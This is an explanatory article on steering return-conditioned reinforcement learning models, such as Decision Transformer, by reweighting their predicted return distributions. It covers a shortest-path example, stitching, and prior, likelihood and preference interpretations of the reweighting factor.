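# Steering sequence models by reweighting their predicted returns

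## Return-conditioned sequence models and the choice of a target return

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that plays a video game or sets prices, learns to act over time for reward. After each action, the agent receives a number that scores the result and finds itself in a new situation. Return-conditioned sequence models are reinforcement learning methods that learn from recordings of past behaviour. A user steers them by specifying how much reward should follow. Reweighting predicted returns automates this choice. The model predicts its own future reward, a formula shifts the prediction towards high values, and the result replaces the number the user would have entered.

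### Basic terms

The *state* is the situation at one step, for instance the picture on a game screen or the angles and speeds of a robot's joints. The *action* is what the agent does there, and the *reward* is the number that comes back. One run from start to finish is an *episode*. The *return* at a given step is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode:

R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T

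Many papers call this quantity the return-to-go. If an episode pays rewards of 2, −1, 3 and 4, its returns at the four steps are 8, 6, 7 and 4. A *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The usual goal is a policy with the highest possible expected return.

Many reinforcement learning systems improve by trial and error, but in *offline* reinforcement learning the learner has only a fixed dataset of past episodes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives the examples of a hospital that cannot assign treatments at random to find the best dose, and a firm that inherits ten years of transaction logs and wants a better pricing rule without running new experiments. Such data often come from several sources of unequal skill. The *data policy*, written μ, is the mixture of behaviours that produced them.

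### Training on returns, states and actions

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, took the transformer, the neural network behind modern language models, and trained it on recorded episodes in place of text. They wrote each episode as one long sequence:

R_1, s_1, a_1, R_2, s_2, a_2, …, R_T, s_T, a_T

Here s is a state and a is an action. The episodes are already over, so we can compute the return at every step by adding up rewards.

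The network takes the last K steps as input, with a return, a state and an action for each step, making 3K tokens (the units a transformer processes). K was 30 for most of the Atari games in the paper. A learned layer turns each return, state and action into a vector of the same length, and the network adds a vector that marks the timestep. A causal mask hides later tokens at each position. At each state token, the network predicts the action that followed, and training adjusts its weights to bring the prediction closer to the recorded action.

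The Decision Transformer is trained by ordinary supervised learning. It learns p(a|h,R), the probability of an action a given the history h (everything up to and including the current state) and the return R that eventually followed. Conventional methods instead estimate the value of each state or action and correct those estimates against other estimates. This procedure, called bootstrapping, can become unstable, and the Decision Transformer does not use it. In the standard version, only the actions count towards the training error. Chen and colleagues did not find it necessary to predict states or returns as well.

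### The run-time loop

When the model acts in an environment, the episode's rewards are not yet known, so there is no return to compute. Someone has to give the model a number, called the *target return*, in place of the actual return it received during training. The standard loop runs as follows.

1. Put the target return and the starting state into the model's context.
2. Let the model produce an action, and carry it out.
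3. Observe the reward and the next state.
4. Subtract the reward from the target, and add the new target and the new state to the context.
5. Repeat until the episode ends.

Subtracting each reward from the target return keeps the sequence in the form the model was trained on, because in every training episode each return equals the previous return minus the reward just received. An exercise in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) starts with a target of 100. After rewards of 10, 5 and −2, the target becomes 90, 85 and then 87. It rises after the negative reward because more reward is now needed to reach the original 100.

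The target return can have a practical meaning. In *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* (2026), a Decision Transformer controls traffic signals for emergency vehicles. A dispatcher can set a high target to clear the road aggressively for them or a low one to limit the disruption to everyone else.

### Why the model needs a target

The simplest way to learn from recordings is *behaviour cloning*: train a model to imitate the recorded actions and ignore the returns. A cloned policy reproduces the data policy μ, good and bad play together. The relation to the return-conditioned model is a line of probability:

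p(a|h) = Σ_R p(R|h) · p(a|h,R)

The left side is what cloning learns, and the right side splits it up by outcome, where p(R|h) is the fraction of episodes passing through history h that earned return R. Suppose 90 of 100 recorded episodes turn left at some junction and earn 10, while the other 10 turn right and earn 50. A clone that samples its actions goes left nine times in ten, while a model conditioned on a return of 50 goes right. The two are trained the same way, except that the second model also receives the returns, and at run time someone specifies which return to match.

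Chen and colleagues ran both methods on simulated robots that learn to run or hop. One kind of dataset came from a single policy of medium skill, and the other was an agent's full training history up to that level. Scores are scaled so that 100 is expert performance.

| Robot | Single policy: cloning | Single policy: Decision Transformer | Training history: cloning | Training history: Decision Transformer |
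|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 43.1 | 42.6 | 4.3 | 36.6 |
| Hopper | 63.9 | 67.6 | 27.6 | 82.7 |
| Walker | 77.3 | 74.0 | 36.9 | 66.6 |

When the data come from a single policy, the target return makes little difference. When the data are mixed, behavior cloning performs much worse, while the return-conditioned model keeps most of its performance. The gap is wider in a small grid world where the agent must pick up a key, cross an empty room and reach a door. After training on 10,000 episodes of random movement, behavior cloning succeeded 1.6% of the time and the Decision Transformer 94.6%.

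Another way to get good behaviour from mixed data, without a target return, is to discard the bad episodes and clone the rest. On the robot datasets, cloning the best 10% of the data did about as well as the Decision Transformer, with an average score of 56.7 against 56.1. On Atari, where the experiments used only 1% of the available recordings, the same filter left too little data to learn from, and cloning scored 28.5 in Breakout against the Decision Transformer's 267.5.

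Behavior cloning can still work well on mixed data. Rawat simulated a retailer pricing perishable stock, with logged prices that were already close to optimal. Cloning earned 96.8% of the best achievable return and the Decision Transformer earned 96.3%. When Rawat replaced most of the logged prices with random ones, cloning still earned at least 95%, while the Decision Transformer fell to 86%. The sensible price was still the most common one in each situation, so a model that picked the most common action did well. Conditioning on a return helps when the most common action is poor and the data also contain a better one.

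### Targets set by hand

Chen and colleagues chose the target return for each task themselves. Their targets for Breakout and Pong (90 and 20) were about the highest return in each dataset, and those for Qbert and Seaquest (2,500 and 1,450) were about five times the highest. They based the robot targets on expert performance, but used half the expert level for HalfCheetah, which worked better because its datasets held lower returns relative to an expert's.

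Finding out that a target of half the expert level works better requires running the model and looking at the scores, but offline learning is meant for cases where running it is impractical or impossible. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that the target return adds considerably to the work of tuning when its right value is unknown, and can lead to optimal results when it is known.

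A target return that is too low leads to a low return. As Bista notes, the agent may then imitate mediocre episodes. The agent can also exceed its target before the episode ends. If it has earned 25 against a target of 20, the remaining return in its context is −5, and in a game with only positive rewards, no training sequence contains a negative remaining return.

If the target return is too high, the model has no examples of the behaviour it is meant to produce. Rawat calls this an extrapolation request and points out that the training objective does not constrain what the model does in that case. The mismatch can also grow during the episode. If the target is five times the best return in the data and the agent matches that best return, the context still holds four fifths of the target at the last step, when the remaining returns in the recorded episodes are close to zero. Even so, Wang,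 Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (RTG is short for return-to-go) that people generally start above the theoretical maximum to push the model towards better episodes. They add that a value too far in either direction hurts performance.

Whether a target return is too high also depends on the situation. A return of 50 may be routine from one starting position and unattainable from another, and a single target fixed before the episode starts cannot reflect this difference.

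### Reading a return forecast before acting

The model itself can supply the missing information if it learns to predict returns as well as take them as input. For one test in the grid world with the key, Chen and colleagues modified the network to output returns as well, and its estimate of success changed depending on whether the agent picked up the key. They used return prediction to choose targets only in a small shortest-path experiment.

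The order of the tokens then starts to matter. In the original sequence each return stands before the state of the same step, so a forecast made at that position leaves out the newest observation. If the ball has just slipped past the paddle, the forecast does not yet take it into account. Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, moved the return behind the observation:

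…, observation, return, action, reward, …

They also converted returns to whole numbers from −20 to 100, so that the network could assign a probability to each of the 121 values, as a language model does for each possible next word. The training loss included errors on returns and rewards as well as actions. The stated purpose of the new order was to let the network predict a distribution over returns and sample from it, so that users didn't have to pick an expert-level return by hand.

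At each step, the model takes in the observation and outputs p(R|h), its *predicted return distribution* given the history h. A value of R is then added to the context, and the model outputs an action consistent with that return. Because the model predicts a new distribution at every step, there is no need to keep a target return and subtract each reward from it.

To improve on the data policy, the agent has to shift its choice of R towards high returns that are still plausible under the model. If it samples R directly from p(R|h), the two stages recombine into the sum given earlier, and the agent imitates the data policy. Lee and colleagues applied this shift to a single model trained on 41 Atari games, using recordings of agents at every stage from beginner to expert. It outscored the same network trained by behavioural cloning in 31 of the 41 games, though they trained each model only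 once.

### Where these models stand in 2026

The 2021 design is still a common starting point. *Decision Titan* (2026), a study of long-term memory in offline reinforcement learning, presents it as background and credits it with avoiding many of the instabilities of value estimation. Other work simplifies it. In *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that only the most recent return affects the predicted action, and they give the transformer only observations and actions. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, by the same Peking University group, also removes the returns from the sequence, making it a third shorter, and reports better scores than the standard model. Both designs still need a target return.

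Researchers disagree about whether the models respond to their targets. Chen and colleagues found requested and achieved returns highly correlated on every task they plotted, with a nearly perfect match for HalfCheetah. In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) tested several later variants at closely spaced targets and found that achieved returns were far from the requested ones, and that in HalfCheetah they barely changed with the target. The training data may explain some of this difference. The 2021 curves for the robots came from the training-history datasets, which cover a wide range of skill, and a model trained on a narrow range has few examples of how behaviour differs between returns. Yang and Zhang add a second network that estimates the value of actions, and penalise the model during training whenever a higher target leads to an action of lower estimated value.

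*Auditing Return Conditioning as a Control Knob* (2026) examined a recommendation system using only logged data and found no evidence that changing the target improved the reward. Because the test did not run the system in a closed loop, it cannot settle how a deployed system would behave. Earlier work also questioned whether conditioning on returns is worthwhile. In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) trained a simpler network to imitate only the better episodes, and it matched or beat the Decision Transformer on tasks where rewards are rare.

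How to choose the target return is also an open question. Bista lists calibrating targets for each task among the unsolved problems of multi-game models, and sets a research exercise on automatically choosing a target for a drone network whose conditions keep changing. Researchers have proposed several automatic methods, including the one in *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025).

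## A prior over returns: the shortest-path example

Chen and colleagues first reweighted predicted returns in a small problem, finding the shortest path through a graph. The Decision Transformer paper uses this problem as an opening illustration and gives the details in an appendix. The training data contained only random walks, and the model had to generate short paths without being given the length of the shortest one.

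The model learned to predict returns from random walks too, so it mostly predicted long routes. To favour short ones, Chen and colleagues multiplied the predicted probability of each return R by a factor that they call a prior. We call this factor the *return prior* and write it as w(R).

### The graph and the random walks

A directed graph is a set of points, called nodes, with one-way links between them, called edges. The experiment used a random directed graph with 20 nodes and an "edge sparsity coefficient" of 0.1. The training data were 1,000 random walks of T = 10 steps each.

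The state is the number of the agent's current node, and the action is the number of the node it tries to reach next. The agent moves if an edge leads there and otherwise stays where it is. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal node, where the reward is 0.

The return is therefore minus the number of steps left to the goal. An agent that will reach the goal in three steps has a return of −3, and the shortest path has the highest return. A walk that doesn't reach the goal has no count of steps left, and a diagram in the paper marks its nodes with −∞.

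### The rule

In this experiment the transformer predicts returns as well as actions, and the return prior favours the returns that belong to short paths. For a path of k steps, the prior is

w(k) ∝ T + 1 − k

where ∝ means "proportional to". With T = 10, a one-step path has weight 10 and a ten-step path has weight 1. The full rule raises this weight to the tenth power:

q(R|h) ∝ p(R|h) · w(R)^10

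Here p(R|h) is the model's forecast, as before, and q(R|h) is the reweighted one. The products do not add up to 1, so we divide each by their total. The calculation uses only the model and the formula, so nobody has to enter the optimal path length. Chen and colleagues add that earlier work on controllable text generation used priors for similar purposes.

The notation in the appendix is loose. It defines the prior for a *return* equal to k, but the returns here are negative. Taken literally, the formula would give a return of −3 a weight of 14 and a return of −10 a weight of 21, which favours the longest paths. So k must be the number of steps. The appendix also writes the rule with an equals sign but omits the division by the total weight.

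One sentence in the conference supplement reads "we do assume knowledge of the optimal path length upfront", but "do" should be "do not", because two sentences later the supplement gives the optimal path length as an example of information the method doesn't need.

### A worked example

Suppose that at some node the model predicts four possible path lengths, with most of the probability on the long ones. The last two columns show the reweighted forecast with the weight unchanged (exponent 1) and with the weight raised to the tenth power, as Chen and colleagues did.

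| Steps to goal, k | Return | Model's forecast | Weight, 11 − k | Exponent 1 | Exponent 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3 | 0.05 | 8 | 0.15 | 0.855 |
| 5 | −5 | 0.15 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.144 |
| 8 | −8 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | −10 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.19 | almost 0 |

With exponent 1, the four products are 0.40, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.50, which add up to 2.70. The three-step path therefore has a probability of 0.40/2.70, or about 15%. That is triple the model's original 5%, but the agent would still choose an eight-step or ten-step path more than half the time. With exponent 10, the three-step path has a weight of 8^10, or about 1.07 billion, compared with 1 for the ten-step path, and the agent aims for three steps about 86% of the time.

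### From the sampled return to the action

The model samples a return, say −3, from the reweighted forecast and adds it to the context. It then predicts an action to match that return, as any Decision Transformer does.

Suppose one of the edges leads to a node B. In the training data, all of the three-step paths from the current node began with the move to B, as did 60% of the five-step paths, 20% of the eight-step paths and 10% of the ten-step paths. The probability that the agent moves to B is

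π(B|h) = Σ_R q(R|h) · p(B|h,R)

This distribution over actions is the *induced policy*. Without a return prior, the agent moves to B 25% of the time, as often as the random walks did. With an exponent of 1 it does so 43% of the time, and with an exponent of 10, 94%. The return prior favors the move to B only indirectly, by making short paths more likely, because short paths in the data tended to start with that move.

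After the agent moves, the model predicts returns again from the new node, and the cycle repeats until the agent reaches the goal or runs out of steps.

### Results

The transformer's paths were much shorter than the random walks and close to the shortest possible. The paper shows this in a histogram of path lengths, with no average or failure rate.

An exponent of 0 would leave the forecast unweighted, and sampling from the unweighted forecast imitates the data policy, so the random walks in the histogram show roughly what that exponent would do. The paper reports no results for any positive exponent other than 10 and does not explain why it uses 10. A smaller exponent might have worked equally well.

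Chen and colleagues give two reasons for the good results. Sometimes a random walk in the training data already contained the shortest path, and the model reproduced it. In other cases, the model combined pieces of several walks into a path that no training walk contained. These new paths made up 15.8% of the total.

The remaining 84.2% were already in the data, which is unsurprising for a graph of this size. If the coefficient of 0.1 is the probability of an edge from any node to any other, the graph has about 38 edges (20 × 19 × 0.1), or roughly two leaving each node. A random walk with two exits at every node follows a given three-step route about one time in eight. A thousand walks would then contain most short routes many times over, and the model mainly had to pick them out from the long ones.

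The setting was also favourable because every move's outcome was certain. If a recorded walk reached the goal in three steps, an agent that copies it will too. When outcomes depend partly on chance, a high return may have come from luck, and copying the actions may not reproduce it.

Chen and colleagues ran the experiment on one small graph and, for simplicity, used no return prior anywhere else in the paper. Their project page describes the graph example without the prior, as conditioning on a large return. Their released code covers only the Atari and robot experiments, so it does not clarify the loose notation or show what weight the walks that missed the goal received.

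### Stitching and dynamic programming

*Stitching* means combining parts of different recorded episodes into a better one. It matters in offline reinforcement learning because the data may contain every step of a good solution, but not all in the same episode. The usual method is *dynamic programming*, which computes the value of each situation from the values of the situations that can follow it.

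*Q-learning Decision Transformer* (Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez, 2022) gives an example with only two recorded episodes. Both start at node S, and each ordinary step has a reward of −1.

- The first episode goes from S to node 1, then to node 2, then to the goal. Its return is −3.
- The second goes from S directly to node 2, then falls into a failure state, which costs 10. Its return is −11.

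The best route is from S to node 2 and then to the goal, with a return of −2. Each of its two steps is in the data, but neither episode contains both.

Q-learning, a widely used form of dynamic programming, finds this route by working backwards. The best recorded move from node 2 leads to the goal and gives a reward of −1, so node 2 is worth −1. Moving from S to node 2 is then worth −1 − 1 = −2, while moving from S to node 1 is worth −3. The failure in the second episode does not lower the value of moving to node 2, because an agent at node 2 can choose a different move.

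A return-conditioned model learns from whole episodes, so it associates the move from S to node 2 with a return of −11. If we ask it for −2, the closest return in its training data at S is −3, and it goes to node 1. A return prior does not solve the problem. At S the model predicts −3 and −11 with equal probability, so −2 has probability zero, and reweighting cannot change that. The reweighted forecast favours −3, and the agent again takes the longer route.

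On the random graph, the model did not need dynamic programming because the data were so plentiful. Chen and colleagues computed each return by counting the steps in a finished walk, and never replaced the rest of a walk with a better continuation from another. But many walks passed through each node, and some happened to reach the goal quickly, so the return prior only had to select those.

### How new paths can arise

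The new paths still need an explanation, since the model had no procedure for joining walks. One possibility is the fresh forecast at each node. Take two walks:

- A → B → C → D → goal
- E → B → goal

Only the first walk includes A, so an agent that starts there samples a return of −4 and moves to B. Both walks pass through B, one with three steps left and the other with one. If the new forecast depends only on the current node, it assigns each of these options a probability of one half, and the tenth power raises the probability of the one-step option to about 90%. The agent will probably reach the goal in two steps, by a route that neither walk took. Under the standard loop, the target at B would be −3 and the agent would follow the first walk to its end.

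However, in the appendix's formula, each forecast also depends on the earlier returns. In the training walks, a return of −4 is always followed by −3. A network that had learned this perfectly would predict −3 at B with certainty, so the return prior would have no effect after the first step. The agent could still join two walks by switching at B to another walk with three steps left, but the new path would be no shorter than the recorded one.

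The 15.8% may include both kinds. Chen and colleagues do not report how many of the new paths were shorter than every recorded path from the same starting node, so the figure measures only how often the model produced a new path, which is a weaker result than improving on the data.

### Later tests of stitching

Rawat writes that return-conditioned models cannot stitch together parts of suboptimal episodes. Most later evidence indicates that they do this badly, but "cannot" is too strong.

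Yamagata and colleagues ran a test much like the graph experiment. An agent must cross a grid of 36 squares by the shortest route, with a reward of −10 per step and 100 at the goal, so the best possible return is 50. The data were 100 random episodes, excluding any with a positive return. The best remaining episode had a return of −10, and the average was −415.5. The researchers set the Decision Transformer's target to 50 by hand and compared it with conservative Q-learning, a version of Q-learning for offline data, and with their own hybrid of the two.

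| Method | Best score during training | Score at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | 40.0 | 38.0 |
| Decision Transformer | 15.9 | −18.1 |
| Q-learning Decision Transformer | 42.2 | 31.1 |

At its best, the Decision Transformer did better than every episode in its data, so it must have recombined parts of them to some extent. But it lost this advantage by the end of training, and we could find the best point to stop only by running the agent. The test also had a tenth as many episodes as the graph experiment, no good episodes, and a fixed target instead of a return prior, so we can't tell which of these differences caused the different result.

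Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Free from Bellman Completeness*, proved that return-conditioned models can fail to find the best policy even when the outcome of every move is certain and the data include every action in every state. One of their proofs uses two mediocre episodes with the same return but different first moves. If we ask for a higher return than either achieved, the equal returns give the model no basis for choosing between those moves. The proof assumes that the model responds to this unfamiliar request by mixing the behaviours it has seen, so it sometimes picks the wrong move. These theorems show that such models fail on some problems, but the models could still succeed on a random graph.

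Zhou and colleagues also tested stitching in a maze where a ball must roll to a goal. Half the recorded episodes took a detour to the goal, and the other half covered only the first part of the direct route. The best recorded episode had a return of 71.8. The Decision Transformer averaged 57.2, and Zhou and colleagues' own method averaged 91.5. Their method learns a simulator from the data, generates new episodes in it, keeps those whose predicted return is higher than any in the data, and trains a return-conditioned model on them.

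*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (2024) offers an explanation by treating stitching as a problem of generalisation. (TD, or temporal-difference, learning is the family of methods that includes Q-learning.) To stitch, a model has to handle a state and a goal that never occurred together in training, even if it has seen each separately. Ordinary supervised learning gives no reason to expect this, however large the dataset or the model. But *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) found that methods without TD learning can stitch too, and that larger networks help.

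Researchers have added stitching to Decision Transformers in several ways, including the intermediate waypoints and variable-length context listed by Wang and colleagues. The hybrid by Yamagata and colleagues changes the training data. It first runs Q-learning, then works backwards through each episode and raises a return wherever the learned value of the next state is higher than the return that followed in that episode. In the two-episode example, node 2 has a learned value of −1, which is better than the −10 that followed it in the second episode. The return for moving from S to node 2 therefore rises from −11 to −2. A model trained on the corrected data predicts −2 and −3 at S, so a return prior can favour the better route.

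## Prior, likelihood or preference: what the added factor means

Chen and colleagues called the factor in their random-graph experiment a prior. A year later, in their Atari model, the Multi-Game Decision Transformer, Lee and colleagues multiplied the forecast p(R|h) by a different factor, which they described as the probability that the agent's behaviour is expert-level. An older description treats such a factor as a statement of how much the designer wants high returns. The choice of description doesn't change the agent's behaviour, but it affects which factors make sense, how we could find out that a factor is wrong, and what it means to raise a factor to the tenth power.

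### Bayes' rule and the expert likelihood

Bayes' rule revises a probability in the light of evidence. The *prior* is the probability before the evidence arrives, and the *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence if a given possibility is true. Their product, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, is the *posterior*. Here the possibilities are the returns, and the evidence is the statement that the agent's behaviour is expert-level:

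P(R|expert, h) = P(expert|R, h) · p(R|h) / P(expert|h)

When the equation is read as Bayes' rule, the model's forecast is the prior and the added factor is the likelihood. Calling the added factor a "return prior" is therefore misleading.

If the factor depends only on the return, we can write it as P(expert|R), the *expert likelihood*. It is then a factual claim, which we could test by asking skilled players to label a thousand recorded episodes as expert or not and measuring the share of expert episodes at each return. We could also multiply in a second likelihood for other evidence, provided the two kinds of evidence are independent given the return. Only the ratios between the likelihoods at different returns matter, since doubling them all has no effect after normalization. We therefore don't need to know how common expert play is overall.

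### Ten copies of the same evidence

In the worked example from the graph, the model gave a ten-step path a probability of 0.50 and a three-step path 0.05, so the odds were 10 to 1 in favour of the long path. The weights were 1 for the long path and 8 for the short one. If the weights are likelihoods, the evidence "this is a good walker" is eight times as probable given the short path as given the long one, and the odds in favour of the long path fall to 10 to 8.

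Raising the weight to the tenth power multiplies the odds by 8 ten times. The example makes only one assumption, but the formula counts it ten times, as if ten judges had assessed the walker independently, each with evidence worth 8 to 1, and all had said "good". The example's 86% for the three-step path is therefore not a believable estimate of how often good walkers take three steps.

Chen and colleagues' exponent is easier to understand as a setting for how strongly to steer than as part of a likelihood. We could consistently call the tenth power a steeper likelihood, and add that nobody defended the original weight as an estimate. But we would then have to claim that a three-step path is about a billion times as likely as a ten-step path to be expert work, which Chen and colleagues do not claim.

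### The Multi-Game Decision Transformer rule

Lee and colleagues assume an expert likelihood that grows exponentially with the return:

P(expert|R) ∝ exp(κ · (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low))

R_low and R_high are the ends of the allowed range of returns, so the fraction runs from 0 to 1. The number κ (kappa) sets the strength. Putting this into Bayes' rule and taking logarithms gives

log q(R|h) = log p(R|h) + κ · (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low) + constant

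where q(R|h) is the reweighted forecast, as before. This is an *exponential tilt*: it multiplies the forecast by exp(βR), with β = κ / (R_high − R_low). The range in the paper is −20 to 100 and κ is 10, so β is 10/120, or one twelfth per unit of return.

The paper also prints the likelihood without the scaling, as exp(κR), and Wu, Wang and Hamaya (2023), in *Elastic Decision Transformer*, use that form for their own model. With κ = 10 and this range of returns, the unscaled version would be 120 times as strong. The pseudocode in the supplement to the paper by Lee, Nachum and colleagues uses the scaled version. At each step of a game it does the following:

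1. Take the recent observations, returns, actions and rewards as context.
2. Compute the model's 121 scores (logits, or unnormalised log-probabilities) for the returns −20, −19, …, 100.
3. Add a bonus to each score, rising evenly from 0 at a return of −20 to 10 at a return of 100.
4. Turn the scores into probabilities and sample a return.
5. Add that return to the context, compute the scores for the actions, and sample an action.
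6. Carry out the action, observe the reward and the next screen, and move the context forward.

Suppose the model considers only three returns possible at some moment in a game:

| Return | Model's forecast | Bonus | Forecast × exp(bonus) | Reweighted forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 2.5 | 7.3 | 0.03 |
| 40 | 0.30 | 5.0 | 44.5 | 0.19 |
| 70 | 0.10 | 7.5 | 180.8 | 0.78 |

The agent will usually aim for 70, to which the model gave a low probability. It will never aim for 100, because the model gave that return zero probability. Lee and colleagues call targets like 70 "high-but-plausible". The blog post *Training Generalist Agents with Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Xu and Lee, 2022) describes the bonus as an "optimality bias" added at run time, and calls setting targets by hand for each game "rather unscalable". The rule needs no extra training because it changes only how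 the program samples from the trained model.

The experiments also used a step that the pseudocode omits. When sampling returns and actions, the program kept only the "top 85th percentile logits", which discards the least likely options, so the agent samples from a trimmed version of the posterior. The supplement does not specify whether the program discarded returns before or after adding the bonus. The order matters because discarding returns first could remove the rare high ones that the bonus is meant to promote.

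The exponential formula also estimates expertise poorly. If a return of 100 means that the play is certainly expert, a return of 30 has an expert likelihood of exp(−5.8), or 0.3%. In Freeway, where the agent scores a point for each road it crosses, all four methods in the paper's comparison scored about 30, so the formula would give good play in this game almost no chance of being expert. The error is harmless within one game, because only ratios between returns matter there. But it suggests that Lee and colleagues chose the formula without measuring how return relates to skill. They say they chose it for its simplicity and expect better methods to follow.

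### Optimality as an observed event

The exponential form comes from *control as inference*, an approach that turns the choice of actions into a question about probability. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets it out by adding a yes-or-no variable O_t to each step, where O_t = 1 means that the step was optimal. Its probability depends on the reward:

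P(O_t = 1|s_t, a_t) = exp(r_t)

We then pretend to have observed that every step was optimal, and ask which actions the agent probably took. The likelihoods of the steps multiply, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents:

exp(r_1) · exp(r_2) · … · exp(r_T) = exp(r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T)

The result is the exponential of the return, so an episode's posterior probability is its original probability times exp(return). Repeated multiplication is valid here because each factor concerns a different step, but a strength κ above 1 still counts each step's evidence more than once.

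Levine concedes that the formula may look "peculiar and arbitrary". It also requires rewards of zero or less, since the exponential of a positive number exceeds 1 and cannot be a probability. Rawat mentions that replacing the optimality variable with a plain positive weight avoids this restriction. However, the weight can then no longer be interpreted as a probability. Rawat classifies the whole approach as "computation, not statistical inference".

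*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) goes further and argues that the approach does not perform valid inference about which actions are optimal. The agent treats optimality as observed even though it does not know the optimal policy, and the resulting posteriors can be arbitrarily poor. The practical failures the paper describes occur in tasks that need deep exploration, so they do not carry over directly to the Multi-Game Decision Transformer, which learns from a fixed dataset and doesn't explore. The objection to the interpretation still applies, because the model's "expert" observation is also fictional.

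### What a real prior would look like

A prior over returns would be a belief about how common each return is before we look at the current situation. The training data already contain one: the share p(R) of recorded episodes with each return. Bayes' rule splits the model's forecast accordingly:

p(R|h) ∝ p(h|R) · p(R)

To replace the prior p(R) with p_new(R), we multiply by p_new(R) / p(R). Multiplying by w(R) instead makes the new prior proportional to p(R) · w(R). For example, if the data contain ten ten-step walks for every three-step walk, and we weight ten-step walks by 1 and three-step walks by 8, the new prior still favors ten-step walks by 10 to 8. If we want to use w(R) as a prior, we should check whether we believe the resulting mixture.

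As a forecast, the mixture is usually wrong when we adopt it, and it can come true only because the agent acts on it. *Active inference*, a theory from neuroscience, accepts this kind of biased expectation. In that theory, an agent expects rewarding observations and acts to make them happen. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) compares active inference with control as inference and finds that they differ mainly in where they put the goal. Active inference puts it into the prior, while control as inference puts it into a likelihood and leaves the model of the world unbiased. In the paper's comparison, this difference changes how the agents explore.

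The Multi-Game Decision Transformer fits the second arrangement. Its network learns to forecast returns from the data, and the program adds the goal afterwards, so p(R|h) still gives the model's forecast without the bonus.

### The factor as a preference

The same formula also follows from a trade-off, with no mention of experts or evidence. Suppose we want a distribution of returns q with a high average, but we do not want it to stray far from the model's forecast p. A standard measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

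KL(q‖p) = Σ_R q(R) · log(q(R) / p(R))

It is zero when the two are identical and grows as q moves away. We then look for the q that maximises

Σ_R q(R) · R − (1/β) · KL(q‖p)

Let q* be the tilted forecast, proportional to p(R) · exp(βR). The expression above equals −(1/β) · KL(q‖q*) plus a constant. The divergence is smallest when q equals q*, so the tilted forecast is the best choice. The same argument works for any other positive factor w(R), with log w(R) in place of βR. Every such factor therefore expresses a preference, with log w(R) as the value the designer gives to each return.

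Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) published a derivation of this kind in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, two years before the Decision Transformer. They maximised the expected return while keeping the new distribution of episodes and returns within a fixed KL divergence of the old one. In their solution, the new policy should generate the same episodes as before for a given return, which ordinary supervised learning can achieve. The returns should follow the old distribution times exp(R/β). Their β is a temperature, the inverse of ours, so a large value means a weak tilt.

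The first part does not account for luck, because the derivation assumes that the environment's responses are independent of the return we ask for. This assumption is exactly true only when outcomes are certain.

In practice, Kumar and colleagues greatly simplified the second part. They modelled the target returns with a single bell curve that ignored the current state, and in final tests they set the target to its mean plus one standard deviation. On fixed datasets from one mediocre policy, the version that conditions on returns did about as well as behaviour cloning, which agrees with the single-policy robot results of Chen and colleagues. A version that conditions on how much better an action is than the average for its state outperformed the data.

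Trading reward off against closeness to the original model is mathematically identical to a Bayesian update. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show this for language models trained to please human raters, with the original model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for agents built on language models. The strength of the tilt can therefore be read either as the weight given to reward or as the strength of the evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that a strong penalty on moving away from the original model corresponds to a modest update, as if from weak evidence.

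Korbak and colleagues argue that the Bayesian view is useful because it separates two kinds of failure. The factor may describe the wrong goal, as when κ is badly chosen, or the program may fail to sample from the distribution the factor defines, as when the network's output does not depend on its target return.

An agent's choices don't show whether a factor represents a belief or a desire. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, show how to move a factor from one to the other. For example, if a gamble pays 0 or 2 with equal probability, multiplying each probability by 1 plus the payoff and rescaling gives probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4. Dividing each payoff by the factor applied to its probability gives payoffs of 0 and 2/3. The expected payoff falls from 1 to 1/2, but if we do this to every available gamble,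 their order stays the same, and so does the agent's choice. Reweighting predicted returns changes the probabilities without adjusting the returns to compensate, which is why it changes behaviour.

Of the three readings, preference fits current practice best. It allows any positive factor and any exponent, and we judge the factor by whether we like the resulting behaviour. Under the stronger Bayesian reading, q(R|h) is the distribution of returns an expert would get, but neither Chen and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues collected the evidence to support this.

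### The induced policy

The factor applies to returns, but the agent has to choose actions. Recall the formula for the induced policy:

π(a|h) = Σ_R q(R|h) · p(a|h,R)

Bayes' rule lets us rewrite the second term. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the step for return-conditioned policies in general:

p(a|h,R) = μ(a|h) · p(R|h,a) / p(R|h)

In words, an action is more common among episodes with return R if taking it makes that return more likely. Since q(R|h) is p(R|h) · w(R) divided by its total, p(R|h) cancels and we get

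π(a|h) = μ(a|h) · E[w(R)|h,a] / E[w(R)|h]

Here E[w(R)|h,a] is the average factor over recorded episodes that continued from h with action a, and E[w(R)|h] is the average over all actions. The agent starts from the data policy and makes each action more or less likely according to its average factor.

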